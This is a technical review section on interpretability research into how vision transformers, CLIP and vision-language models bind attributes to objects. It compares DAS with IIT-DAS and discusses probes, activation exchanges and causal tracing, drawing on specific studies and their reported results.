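DAS and IIT-DAS use nearly the same exchange, but their scores mean different things. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed, so a high score is evidence about the original network. IIT-DAS changes the weights until the exchange works, so a high score shows that the network can learn the variable, not that it already had it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) draws the distinction in terms of the causal model, which the researcher supplies in both methods, then tests with DAS or imposes with IIT-DAS.

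The fine-tuned CLIP of Lepori and colleagues falls between these cases. Fine-tuning may have created or strengthened its shape and colour variables, but it rewarded only correct answers, not keeping the two properties apart, so their separation is still a finding about what this training produces. In the networks trained with the disentanglement loss, the researchers chose which layer and dimensions should represent shape, so finding it there would show only that training had worked.

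A variable imposed by training still needs testing. Geiger and colleagues proved that IIT makes interventions on the network have the same effects as those on the causal model only when the loss is exactly zero, which they do not expect in practice. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains the decisions of classifiers that combine images and text, nevertheless describes IIT as guaranteeing this match. In the digit task, IIT without typed exchanges reached 99 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on training images but only 17 per cent on test images, so the network had learned variables that worked only for familiar arrangements.

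The subspace in Zur and colleagues' model is also not evidence that the original CLIP had a variable for a text's purpose. The original CLIP may have encoded whether a text was a description or a caption, but it preferred descriptions only half the time, so any such information did not affect its scores as the causal model requires.

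## How do vision transformers and CLIP tie an attribute to its object?

A network that represents only which attributes are present can't tell a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. Working out which attributes go together is called the binding problem. Vision transformers seem to solve much of it through location, because an object's colour and shape are in the same patch tokens. CLIP's task is harder because it compares a caption with a single vector for the whole image. It picks the caption with the colours swapped almost half the time.

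### Why a colour subspace does not settle it

Lepori and colleagues could change the colour of one object by exchanging a subspace in its tokens, but not when they took the value from the wrong object. However, they chose which tokens to edit, and each object filled its own patches, so they had already singled out the object by its position in the image. The network may also rely on position. If the tokens on the left hold "red" and "cube" and those on the right hold "blue" and "ball", the network needs no further label to record that the cube is red.

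This works only while the tokens stay apart. In the earlier (s, c) code for shape and colour, averaging the two objects in a scene gives

```
red square, blue circle:   (1, 1) and (−1, −1)   average (0, 0)
blue square, red circle:   (1, −1) and (−1, 1)   average (0, 0)
```

The scenes become identical, although every token keeps colour and shape separate. If each token also holds the third number e·s·c, the averages are (0, 0, e) and (0, 0, −e), which still distinguish the two pairings of colour and shape. This third number can make a colour exchange fail. A network that must summarise a scene in one vector therefore benefits from some mixing of colour and shape, even though such mixing would count against it in a search for separate variables.

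### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Even in the patch tokens, location is not enough for an object that covers many patches, because the network also has to determine which patches go together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to judge whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. For two tokens x and y, the probe computes the probability

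```
sigmoid(xᵀ W y + b)
```

where W is a learned matrix and the vision transformer stays frozen. The probe multiplies the tokens for a good reason. Suppose one entry is +1 in every patch of one object and −1 in every patch of another. The product is +1 for patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. The sum is 2 or −2 for patches of the same object and 0 otherwise, so no single threshold on the sum can separate the cases. In DINOv2-Large, the product probe did clearly better than a linear one from the middle layers onwards.

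Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The last column shows how much of the remaining 27.4 per cent each network's best layer recovered.

| Network | Best accuracy (%) | Share of baseline errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 |
| ImageNet classification (ViT-L) | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 82.9 | 38 |
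| MAE (ViT-L) | 76.3 | 14 |

MAE scored about the same as the 77.2 per cent achieved by a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings. The architectures are nearly the same, so Li and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining.

They also made an image with two identical red cars. The middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished the cars, but the last layers increasingly represented them as one object. At the input, identical cars differ only in location. Li and colleagues prove that attention produces identical outputs for two identical patches with the same position vector. Position also became harder to decode late in the network, with error rising markedly at layer 21 of 24.

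One experiment tested whether DINOv2 uses the signal by shuffling the component of each token that the probe reads among the image's patches at layer 18. The table shows the percentage overlap between predicted and true masks, for object classes and for individual objects, and DINO's training loss.

| Component at layer 18 | Classes | Individual objects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
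| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Replaced by its average over the object | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

The rise in the loss is the most useful result because it concerns the network's own training objective, not a segmentation layer that the researchers added. But the shuffled component may hold information besides object membership, such as texture or position, and losing that would raise the loss too. Shuffling a random component of the same size would have shown how much. The gain in the last row is weaker evidence because the researchers used the true outlines to compute the averages. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and task performance.

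### Distance and contours

A probe can score well by joining neighbouring patches, which usually belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output depends on distance. For two patches of the same object, d patches apart, the probability that the probe joins them roughly follows

```
P = a · exp(−d/λ) + c
```

On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, and c was a little over 0.4 for both. The part of CLIP's signal that depends on distance therefore falls to 37 per cent of its initial size within eight patches.

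The signal that remains at long range seems to reflect an object's class more than the individual object. On ADE20K, the probe was about 13 points worse at separating two objects when they belonged to the same class, while a classifier based on plain cosine similarity was 5 or 6 points worse. Singal notes that some decay with distance is expected because nearby patches look alike. Still, a variable that marked which patches form one object should not fade across a large object.

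In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) asked whether networks also follow an object's outline. Their images showed two identical blobs, at most 12 pixels apart, so that neither appearance nor proximity could reveal the answer. They trained the same kind of probe on intact blobs, then tested it on intact blobs and two scrambled versions, one with each patch rotated in place and one with the patches rearranged. Chance accuracy was about 50 per cent.

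| Network | Intact (%) | Better of the two scrambled versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 |
| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 |

A continuous outline evidently helps, though some of the gap may be because the probe was never trained on scrambled images. Accuracy stays far above chance even without the outline.

To find the attention heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori shifted one patch of the outline out of alignment and compared the attention it received from its neighbours with the attention a rotated copy of the same patch received. The most sensitive heads were mostly in the first four layers. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages usually hurt the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and in at least one layer per network this effect was more selective than that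 of removing random heads. They call this result "somewhat preliminary". Because it measures the effect on a probe, it is evidence about how the signal arises rather than whether the network uses it.

MAE's 99 per cent contrasts sharply with its poor score on photographs. MAE may be good only at grouping the patches of a plain blob, which can be traced by its outline, and not those of a photographed object, whose parts look quite different. Either way, the ADE20K result does not mean that MAE has no information about which patches belong together.

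### Object identity in queries and keys

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested whether these vectors distinguish individuals of the same category, such as two zebras.

They compared pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two different zebras in the same image. They used equal numbers of each kind at every distance and direction, so neither category nor proximity can distinguish them. On COCO, proximity alone gave an AUC of 0.79 before this matching and chance afterwards. AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so chance is 0.5. They selected the best head and layer on 102 images from another collection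 and tested them on 1,414 COCO images.

| Network | Attention weights | Similarity of values | Similarity of whole tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.746 | 0.631 | 0.611 |
| DINOv2 | 0.738 | 0.616 | 0.565 |
| MAE | 0.765 | 0.659 | 0.610 |
| ImageNet classification | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.594 |

Individual identity is clearer in where a head attends than in what it transfers. MAE again performs well, this time on photographs, so its signal may be concentrated in a few heads.

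In DINOv2, patches from the same person tend to attend to the same region, even if one is on the head and the other on the torso. The average position of a patch's attention, just two coordinates, distinguished body parts of the same person from body parts of different people with an AUC of 0.935. When a picture contained pasted, exact copies of a zebra, each copy's patches attended to a different region, and moving a copy moved its region.

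Sabri and colleagues then intervened on one head of DINOv2, where five directions in the 64-entry query determine which part of the image receives more attention. In 215 scenes, they took a patch on person A and gave its query the five values from a patch on person B. This is the DAS exchange formula with k = 5, except that the directions come from the layout of the patch grid and not from a search for a desired output. Attention shifted from A towards B, while an equally large change in other directions mostly left it in place. In six of seven other networks, the same edit reversed which person the chosen head attended to more.

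This is much better causal evidence than a probe provides, but it covers little of the network. Later heads that distinguish individuals responded to the edit but still favoured person A. The edit therefore changed one head's attention without changing which person the network as a whole assigns the patch to.

### How much of the pairing fits in one vector

Knowing which patches form an object is still different from knowing which colour goes with which shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the latter in bits. Let F list the colours and shapes present in a scene, O the combinations present, and Z the network's vectors. The binding information beyond the attributes themselves is

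```
I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)
```

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty. If the only possible scenes are a red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball, both equally likely, then F is always the same and H(O | F) is one bit. A vector that only lists attributes supplies none of that bit.

Their main test is far harder, with 18 objects in each image, drawn from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. They trained probes to detect every combination and used the probes' errors to estimate how much uncertainty remained.

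| Part of DINOv2-Large | Probe | Binding information recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | linear | 0.8 |
| Class token | quadratic | 37.9 |
| Class token | deep network | 42.4 |
| All patch tokens | attention, then quadratic | 94.1 |

If information about the attributes themselves is included, the best figures are 48.5 per cent for the class token and 92.2 per cent for the patch tokens. The patch tokens therefore hold nearly all the pairings, and the probe uses location to retrieve them. When the target was a red square and one was present, the probe's attention almost always peaked on that square's patch.

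The class token has no separate spatial positions, so it must encode its pairings differently. An unrestricted quadratic probe recovered 17.9 bits. A probe that multiplies a colour reading by a shape reading, and uses the same colour reading for every red object, recovered only 2.4 bits less. The third number in the toy code stores a product of colour and shape.

CLIP is not unusually poor by this measure. With seven colours and seven shapes, the class token and the average patch token of its ViT-L/14 together held 47.7 per cent of the binding information, compared with 41.8 per cent for DINOv2. Giving CLIP larger images raised its figure to 56.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues caution that their probes show what information can be decoded, and that the network itself may be unable to use it.

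### CLIP holds the pairings but does not match them

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects when it compares an image with a caption. They gave it an image of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, and checked which caption's vector was more similar to the image's. On three sets of computer-generated images, CLIP chose correctly between 50 and 58 per cent of the time. It treats the image and caption much like bags of words, which are unordered lists.

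Both vectors nevertheless contain information about which colour belongs to which object. For each kind of object, a linear probe was trained to name its colour and tested on combinations missing from its training data. On CLEVR, a set of scenes with simple coloured solids, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time from the image vector and 100 per cent from the text vector.

A fairer baseline than the 12 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours is 50 per cent, which a probe could reach by detecting the two colours present and guessing between them. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register attributes without pairing them with objects, and probes on these reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. Probes on CLIP still did better, more clearly for images than for text. In a further test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among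 green spheres and red cubes, where the sphere adds no new colour or shape. Its accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with up to 35 objects.

These successes seem to conflict with the 0.8 per cent that a linear probe scored on DINOv2's class token. But the networks differ, and so does the number of objects to identify. When Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the CLEVR scenes, the accuracy of their image probes fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

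How can both vectors hold the pairing and the comparison miss it? Suppose the image vector is (1, p, 0) and the text vector is (1, 0, q). The 1 stands for the shared colours and shapes, and p and q are +1 if the cube is red and −1 if the ball is. The similarity is

```
(1, p, 0) · (1, 0, q) = 1
```

whatever the values of p and q. If a matrix A moves q into the second place, the similarity becomes 1 + pq, which is 2 for the right caption and 0 for the swapped one.

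Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix for the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving both encoders frozen.

| Image set | CLIP (%) | With the linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals, attributes tied to position) | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 50 | 94 |

On CLEVR, the map raised the cosine similarity between the colour directions of the image and text probes from only 0.20 to 0.75. The gain was smaller on real photographs. In SugarCrepe, a caption-matching test, accuracy on captions with swapped words rose from 62 to 74 per cent, close to the 75 per cent of a CLIP whose encoders had been retrained on altered captions. The map slightly worsened the classification of single objects.

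A linear map can't create an attribute-object pairing that the vectors lack, so the encoders must already have recorded it. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training didn't reward the image and text encoders for recording it in the same way. The other captions in a batch rarely contain the same words in swapped roles, so a list of attributes is enough to pick the right caption. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that retraining the encoders with swapped captions raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

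### The proof that an ideal CLIP cannot do it

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They set out conditions that a perfect CLIP space should meet and prove that it cannot meet them all. For attributes, the argument has two steps. First, an image of two objects should be similar to both objects and dissimilar to everything else, so its vector should point along the sum of the two objects' vectors. Second, giving object x the attribute a should shift its vector slightly towards the text vector for a:

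```
i(x with a) = (1 − δ) · i(x) + p · t(a)
i(y with b) = (1 − δ) · i(y) + q · t(b)
```

Here i is an image vector, t a text vector, and δ, p and q are numbers. Adding the two lines gives

```
(1 − δ) · (i(x) + i(y)) + p · t(a) + q · t(b)
```

Swapping the attributes gives the same sum, so the two scenes have the same vector. Kang and colleagues infer that no retraining or re-projection of CLIP's vectors can fix the problem.

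The linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues is a re-projection, and it works. The two results differ because Kang and colleagues assume that an attribute adds the same vector to whichever object it belongs to, which they themselves call a "strong assumption". In the toy code, it means e = 0. If "red" shifts a cube's vector a little differently from a ball's, the vectors can still add up as in the first step, and their sum preserves the pairing. Real encoders don't satisfy the assumption exactly. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of separate components explained only about half of the variation between image vectors.

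Kang and colleagues argue that their result still holds when the assumption is slightly off. When they added random noise to the vectors in a simulation, the two pairings still had a cosine close to 1. But nearly parallel vectors can be easy to tell apart. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, and dividing the first entry by 10 makes them perpendicular. Rescaling like this helps when the pairing shifts the vectors in a consistent way, which random noise does not do. The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues worked on combinations they had not been trained on, which suggests that the pairing does shift CLIP's vectors consistently.

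The proof therefore describes a space that represents attributes more simply than trained CLIP does. It still helps explain why CLIP's own similarity score is so poor, because the parts of the vectors that depend on which attribute goes with which object are probably small as well as misaligned. Kang and colleagues propose to fix this by keeping the locations. They compare every text token with every patch token and train a small convolutional network on the resulting grid of similarities. On a two-choice test about the colours of natural objects, this raised accuracy from 63.1 to 95.7 per cent.

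### What a DAS test of binding in CLIP would need

No published study appears to have used DAS to look for binding inside CLIP. The nearest intervention is in *TIE* (2026), which reports that masking an attribute in the text encoder's first layer often weakens or removes it in images generated from the text, while masking it in later layers has much less effect. However, losing an attribute is a different failure from attaching it to the wrong object.

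A DAS test needs an output that depends on which attribute goes with which object. CLIP's own choice between captions is unsuitable because it is close to chance even before any activations are exchanged. The researcher could add the linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues to the frozen encoders. Because the encoders are unchanged, any variable found in the image encoder would belong to the original CLIP.

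The images must also separate which colour each object has from where each colour appears. Suppose the base image has a red cube on the left and a blue ball on the right. The table gives the predicted result for three source images, depending on what the exchanged subspace encodes.

| Source (left, right) | Colour at each place | Pairing of colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| blue cube, red ball | blue cube, red ball | blue cube, red ball |
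| blue ball, red cube | blue cube, red ball | red cube, blue ball |
| red ball, blue cube | red cube, blue ball | blue cube, red ball |

Unlike the obvious source in the first row, the other two let us distinguish between the two hypotheses, because they move the objects as well as the colours.

The last column always matches the source's own caption, so a subspace that just copied the final answer would be mistaken for a pairing variable. Adding a third object solves this. Suppose the base also has a green cone and the source a yellow one. Transferring only the pairing in the first row should then give a blue cube, a red ball and a green cone, a combination that neither image shows.

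Finally, the researcher has to decide where to make the exchange. In a vision transformer trained to count, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that inserting the token of an additional object changed the count from 1 to 2 only when done in early layers. Exchanging the object's own patches may not be enough. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that transferring the order of coloured squares reliably also required exchanging the background around them. CLIP's final image vector has no separate positions, so a search there could find only a code for the pairing itself.

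## What do interventions show when an image encoder feeds a language model?

A vision-language model joins an image encoder, often a vision transformer pretrained like CLIP's, to a language model. The encoder produces patch tokens, and a small network called a projector converts them into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. Many models place these vectors in the prompt next to the question. Others, such as LLaMA-3.2, keep them outside the prompt and let some of the language model's layers attend to them. In both designs, a researcher can ask a question such as "What colour is the square on the left?", alter the image tokens and see whether the answer changes. The researcher does not need to fine-tune the encoder on a same-different task first, which Lepori and colleagues did. The answer also depends on which attribute belongs to which object, whereas CLIP's similarity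 score hardly does. However, a failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the language model may not use information that the encoder holds.

### Exchanging squares with and without their background

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues showed five models three coloured squares in a line and asked for the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. Suppose the base image has red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question is which colour is left of green. The source image has red and blue swapped. The researchers copied the source's right-hand tokens, which show a red square, into the base's left-hand position, and the source's left-hand tokens into the base's right-hand position.

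After this exchange, red is still on the left and blue on the right, but the red square's tokens come from an image in which it was on the right. The answer stays "red" if the language model uses the tokens' positions in its input, and becomes "blue" if it uses position information that the encoder stored in the tokens.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the squares together with strips of the background around them changed the answer to "blue", both at the projector's output and in the language model's layers up to about layer 24. The researchers copied whole vectors and did not learn a subspace.

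The first result is surprising because the squares' own tokens contain their order. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on these tokens, and the probes identified the left, middle and right positions almost perfectly. On the blank background, the same probes gave the position of the nearest square.

A small calculation shows how a token can hold a variable even when an exchange at that token fails to change it. Qwen2-VL receives these images as a grid of 12 × 12 tokens. Each square fills four tokens, and each strip is four tokens wide, so a full-height strip has 48 tokens. Suppose every token in a strip holds −1 for "left" or +1 for "right", and the language model adds up these values.

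```
before the exchange      48 × (−1)               = −48   left
square exchanged         4 × (+1) + 44 × (−1)    = −40   left
whole strip exchanged    48 × (+1)               = +48   right
```

Using DAS to look for this variable in the square's four tokens would also fail, because DAS can only insert values that the source contains. So even if an object's tokens score low, the network may still represent the variable elsewhere, or in so many places that changing a few has no effect.

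The successful exchanges of colour and shape in fine-tuned CLIP, which used only object tokens, still hold despite this. But the failures from layer 5 onwards are harder to interpret. Soon after that layer, nearly all attention from the objects goes to the background, so a search confined to the objects could miss information that the network has moved there.

The success of the strip exchange only narrows the location of the order information to two thirds of the image, because the two full-height strips cover 96 of the 144 tokens. Exchanging the background without the squares, or widening the exchanged area gradually, would help locate it more precisely. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses a similar design to study spatial questions. It replaces an object's tokens with an average image vector, shrinks or widens the replaced area by one token, and replaces the same number of random tokens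 as a control.

### When the language model works out the order itself

Cui and colleagues also removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent, still well above the 33 per cent expected by chance. Exchanging only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. Those layers evidently build their own record of the order, on the squares' tokens, when the encoder does not supply one.

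Models differ in how much they rely on each source. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging the strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where exchanging the squares worked after the encoder's information was gone. The model seems to get little usable order information from its encoder, and it answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing the projector's output had no effect, but exchanges worked from layer 1 of the language model onwards. The model also sends features from the middle of its encoder into the language model's early layers, so an exchange at the projector misses part of what the encoder provides.

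In tests on photographs, the researchers added the probes' position directions to all image tokens. This corrected 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on left-right and above-below questions, compared with 13 per cent for random directions. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers picked the strength that worked best for each photograph. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when they chose a single strength on one set of errors and tested it on others. In those tests, across Qwen2-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4b combined, the position directions corrected 33 of 114 errors and random directions corrected 16.

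### Causal tracing in CLIP's encoder

Background tokens may matter in CLIP on its own as well. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measured how much each token contributes to CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added noise to the image, which lowers the similarity, and then restored one token at one layer to the state it had without the noise. The token's contribution is

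```
Γ = (s_restored − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)
```

where s is the similarity. If noise reduces it from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token brings it back to 0.27, then Γ is 0.7. The intervention copies the token's entire state.

Over 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and the token's overlap with the object was only 0.062, and it was low at every layer. In six larger vision-language models, average correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the method used to corrupt the image.

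The overlap measure makes this result weaker than it looks. Overlap is the area shared by the patch and the box around the object, divided by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a 20-patch box scores only 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as evidence that important tokens need not match the object, but that token could lie entirely inside the box. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence. Comparing tokens inside the box with tokens outside it would have avoided the problem.

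Restoring one token also underestimates information that many tokens share. In the example with 48 tokens, restoring any one would barely change the sum. The results are consistent with CLIP spreading information about an object beyond the object's own patches, but they don't identify what the background tokens contain.

### Scatter plots and the handoff to the language model

An experiment with harder questions also found that information spreads across the encoder's tokens. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three models scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes as data points. The models had to count the points, give a point's coordinates, calculate a distance or a mean, or find the point with the lowest or highest value.

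The researchers took pairs of plots and copied whole token states from one to the other at a single layer of the image encoder. They copied the states of only the tokens where either plot had a data point, only the remaining tokens, or all tokens. The intervention succeeded if the model gave the source plot's answer.

At layer 0, copying the data-point tokens worked every time. This follows from the design, because the plots differ only at their points and attention has not yet moved information between patches. In deeper layers, copying these tokens became less effective, while the other tokens kept or gained influence. Copying all the tokens worked better than copying either group alone. Here too, a search limited to the visible objects would miss part of what the language model uses.

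These exchanges show where the encoder holds information that affects the answer, but they do not explain the models' errors. To investigate the errors, Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes to read the coordinates of particular objects, such as the red square, and tested them on combinations of coordinates missing from the training data. The probes scored 100 per cent in all three image encoders. Their scores were lower in the language models, dropping sharply in LLaVA-OneVision but only modestly in InternVL3.

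The models' accuracy in listing coordinates followed a similar pattern. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on crowded ones, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect. Giving LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text substantially improved their answers to most of the basic questions.

The errors therefore seem to arise mainly after the encoder, when the language model has to extract the coordinates from the image tokens. This evidence comes from the probes and the models' answers, not from the exchanges. A probe can read information in a form that the language model never learned to use, so better encoder training might still solve the problem. Difficulty extracting coordinates also doesn't explain every error. On questions about overall patterns, such as how strongly two quantities correlate, correct coordinates made performance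 worse.

### Indices that point to a place

Other experiments followed image information into the language model's attention heads. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) proposed that Qwen2-VL-7B finds an object's attributes in two steps. The model first computes a position index, a vector that stands for a place in the scene regardless of what is there. It then uses this index to retrieve the colour and shape of the object at that place.

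The main test gives the model an image of two objects and a sentence that names one of them, and the model has to complete the sentence with the other. For example, the base image might have a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, while the source image has them the other way round. Both come with the words "This is an image with a red square and a". The correct continuation is "blue" for both images, but the blue circle is on the right in the base and on the left in the source.

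The researchers copied the output of one attention head at the last word from the source to the base. A head that transmits the colour would leave the answer at "blue". A head that transmits the index "left" should make the model retrieve the object on the left of the base image and answer "red". "Red" is wrong for both images, so copying the source's final answer cannot produce it. The researchers found heads with this effect mostly in layers 18 to 21. In a second test, where the missing object's colour differed between the images, they found heads in layers 21 to 27 that transmit the colour itself.

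*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a fuller version of the study, tested seven models and added an earlier step that finds the place of the object already named in the sentence. It estimated each index by averaging head vectors over many images, then subtracted one index and added another. In realistic pictures of two coloured animals, this switched the answer to the other animal more than 79 per cent of the time in every model, using the best of several strengths and numbers of heads. The intervention changes heads' outputs or queries by a fixed difference between averages and does not search for a subspace.

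An experiment by Cui and colleagues supports this order of steps. They copied the whole state of the last word in Qwen2-VL-7B from one image and question (the source) to another (the base). When they copied it in layers 20 to 22, the model answered with the colour at the source's target position in the base image. From layer 23, it answered with the colour at that position in the source image. Two research groups have now found that this model selects a position first and then retrieves a colour.

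The studies disagree about where the image tokens store the index. Assouel and colleagues swapped the index between objects by changing the keys of the objects' patches, which determine how strongly a head attends to them. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They concluded that each object's patches hold its index. But in the experiment with squares, object tokens were not enough.

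The two interventions are not equivalent, because one changed only the keys, in several layers at once, while the other replaced complete states at one layer. The questions also differed, naming the object by its shape in the first case and by its position in the second. A model may depend on the background to work out what lies to the left, but not to retrieve the colour of a place it has already selected. This explanation is not fully satisfying, because exchanging the squares' complete states also changes their keys in later layers.

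The blog post *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* recovered the sequence of steps in most models, but not the result for object patches. This adds to the doubt only weakly, because the replication picked the relevant heads from a single example per condition to save money and had to alter the prompt. However, using 36 examples for one model did not improve the result.

Damaged indices may contribute to binding errors. With 16 objects in a grid, Qwen2-VL-7B named the missing one 79 per cent of the time when the objects were distinctive, but only 59 per cent of the time when they shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last word's whole state at layer 18 with its average over distinctive images that had the same target position, and accuracy rose to 70 per cent. This intervention gives the model the correct position, so accuracy should improve even if the original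 index was only one of several problems.

### Relational matching in the language model

A version of RMTS tests whether a model can also select an image by a relation. Minegishi and colleagues showed models two sample images with a made-up name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two candidate images was also an XXX. Each sample might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One candidate repeats this pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the samples' objects in a different pattern.

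The researchers took the language model's vector at the last token of each image and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each of the six pairs of images. At every layer, they correlated the six similarities with two ideal patterns.

| Pair of images | Grouping by relation | Grouping by objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either sample and the relational match | 1 | 0 |
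| Either sample and the object match | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match and object match | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen3.5-4B and the 9B model, early layers grouped the images by their objects and later layers grouped them by their relation. The change happened about 45 per cent of the way through the 4B model and 30 per cent through the 9B model. The smallest model, 0.8B, grouped images by objects at every layer and chose the relational match half the time, which is chance. The ideal patterns for grouping by object and by relation have a correlation of −0.5, so a strong score on one lowers the other. A falling object score therefore does not prove that later layers have lost information about the objects.

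Minegishi and colleagues ran Gemma-4-26B on two inputs, a source with the relational match as image B and a base with it as image A. They copied the whole output of single attention heads from the source run into the base run, at the position where the model gives its answer. Copying most heads made almost no difference. Copying a head in layer 28 of 30 moved the answer away from the relational match, while copying one in layer 12 moved it towards that match, which suggests that the layer 12 head normally pushes the answer towards the object match. In five other models, the head that pushed most strongly towards the relational match was also in the second half of the language model.

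The researchers then set the most influential relational heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of 60 answers in which Gemma-4-26B chose the relational match.

| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Strongest head | 86.7 | 100 |
| Three strongest heads | 50 | 100 |

These heads are necessary for direct answers, but their outputs may not represent the relation. The base and source have different correct answers, "A" or "B", so copying the output of a head that carries only this letter would have the same effect. This is plausible for a head two layers before the end. Removing such heads could also leave a model that always gives the same letter, which would score exactly 50 per cent because every trial appears in both orders.

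A further test is evidence against this simpler account. Removing the three heads also reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the model answers with a grid of numbers, and reduced it more than removing three random heads did. But most random heads have little effect on anything, so removing heads with equally large effects on some other task would have been a fairer comparison.

The progression from objects to relations resembles what Lepori and colleagues found in fine-tuned CLIP, where a signal for "same" or "different" affected the answer at layer 5 of the image encoder. Minegishi and colleagues measured and changed only the language model, so the encoder may have already computed part of the relation. When the model writes out its reasoning, it can describe the pattern and then take its answer from that text, which would explain why it no longer needs the three heads.

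### Exchanging part of an image token

Copying a complete state cannot show whether a token represents an object's position separately from its colour. Some newer experiments change only part of the state, but they don't use a DAS search to select that part.

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studied three LLaVA models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. The researchers copied image tokens between a picture and a version with a grey edit, in layers 16 to 24 of the language model. Copying the full states recovered 70, 77 and 73 per cent of the edit's effect in the three models. Copying only the components along the 256 directions in which the image tokens vary most, with a separate set for each layer, recovered 63, 69 and 67 per cent. Those directions make up about 6 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, and copying them recovered roughly nine tenths as much of the effect as full copying.

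Removing these directions from the image tokens reversed 34 to 42 per cent of the answers that had followed the picture, but fewer than 5 per cent of those that had followed prior knowledge. The subspace evidently carries visual information that the models use. The method selects directions by how much they vary, so it would include colour, shape and position if all three varied strongly. The subspace is therefore not a variable for any particular attribute.

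Wang and Xu (*Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, 2026) exchanged directions associated with spatial position in ten models. They built these directions from earlier evidence about how models encode position and tested them at different layers and tokens. The exchanges influenced the answers only from the middle layers onwards, whereas exchanging whole strips in the experiment with squares worked as early as the projector's output. The results may differ because a few directions don't capture all the position information that the early layers pass on, or because the tokens that Wang and Xu changed didn't include enough of the background.

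A DAS search could help separate these explanations. The images of coloured squares are a good starting point because exchanging whole strips already has the predicted effect. The search would learn one subspace and exchange it in every token of the two strips. The source's squares should have new colours, such as black and brown, to test whether position is separate from colour. If the subspace holds only position, the answer should change from "red" to "blue", and never to a colour that appears only in the source.

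## How can a search find a variable that the network does not use?

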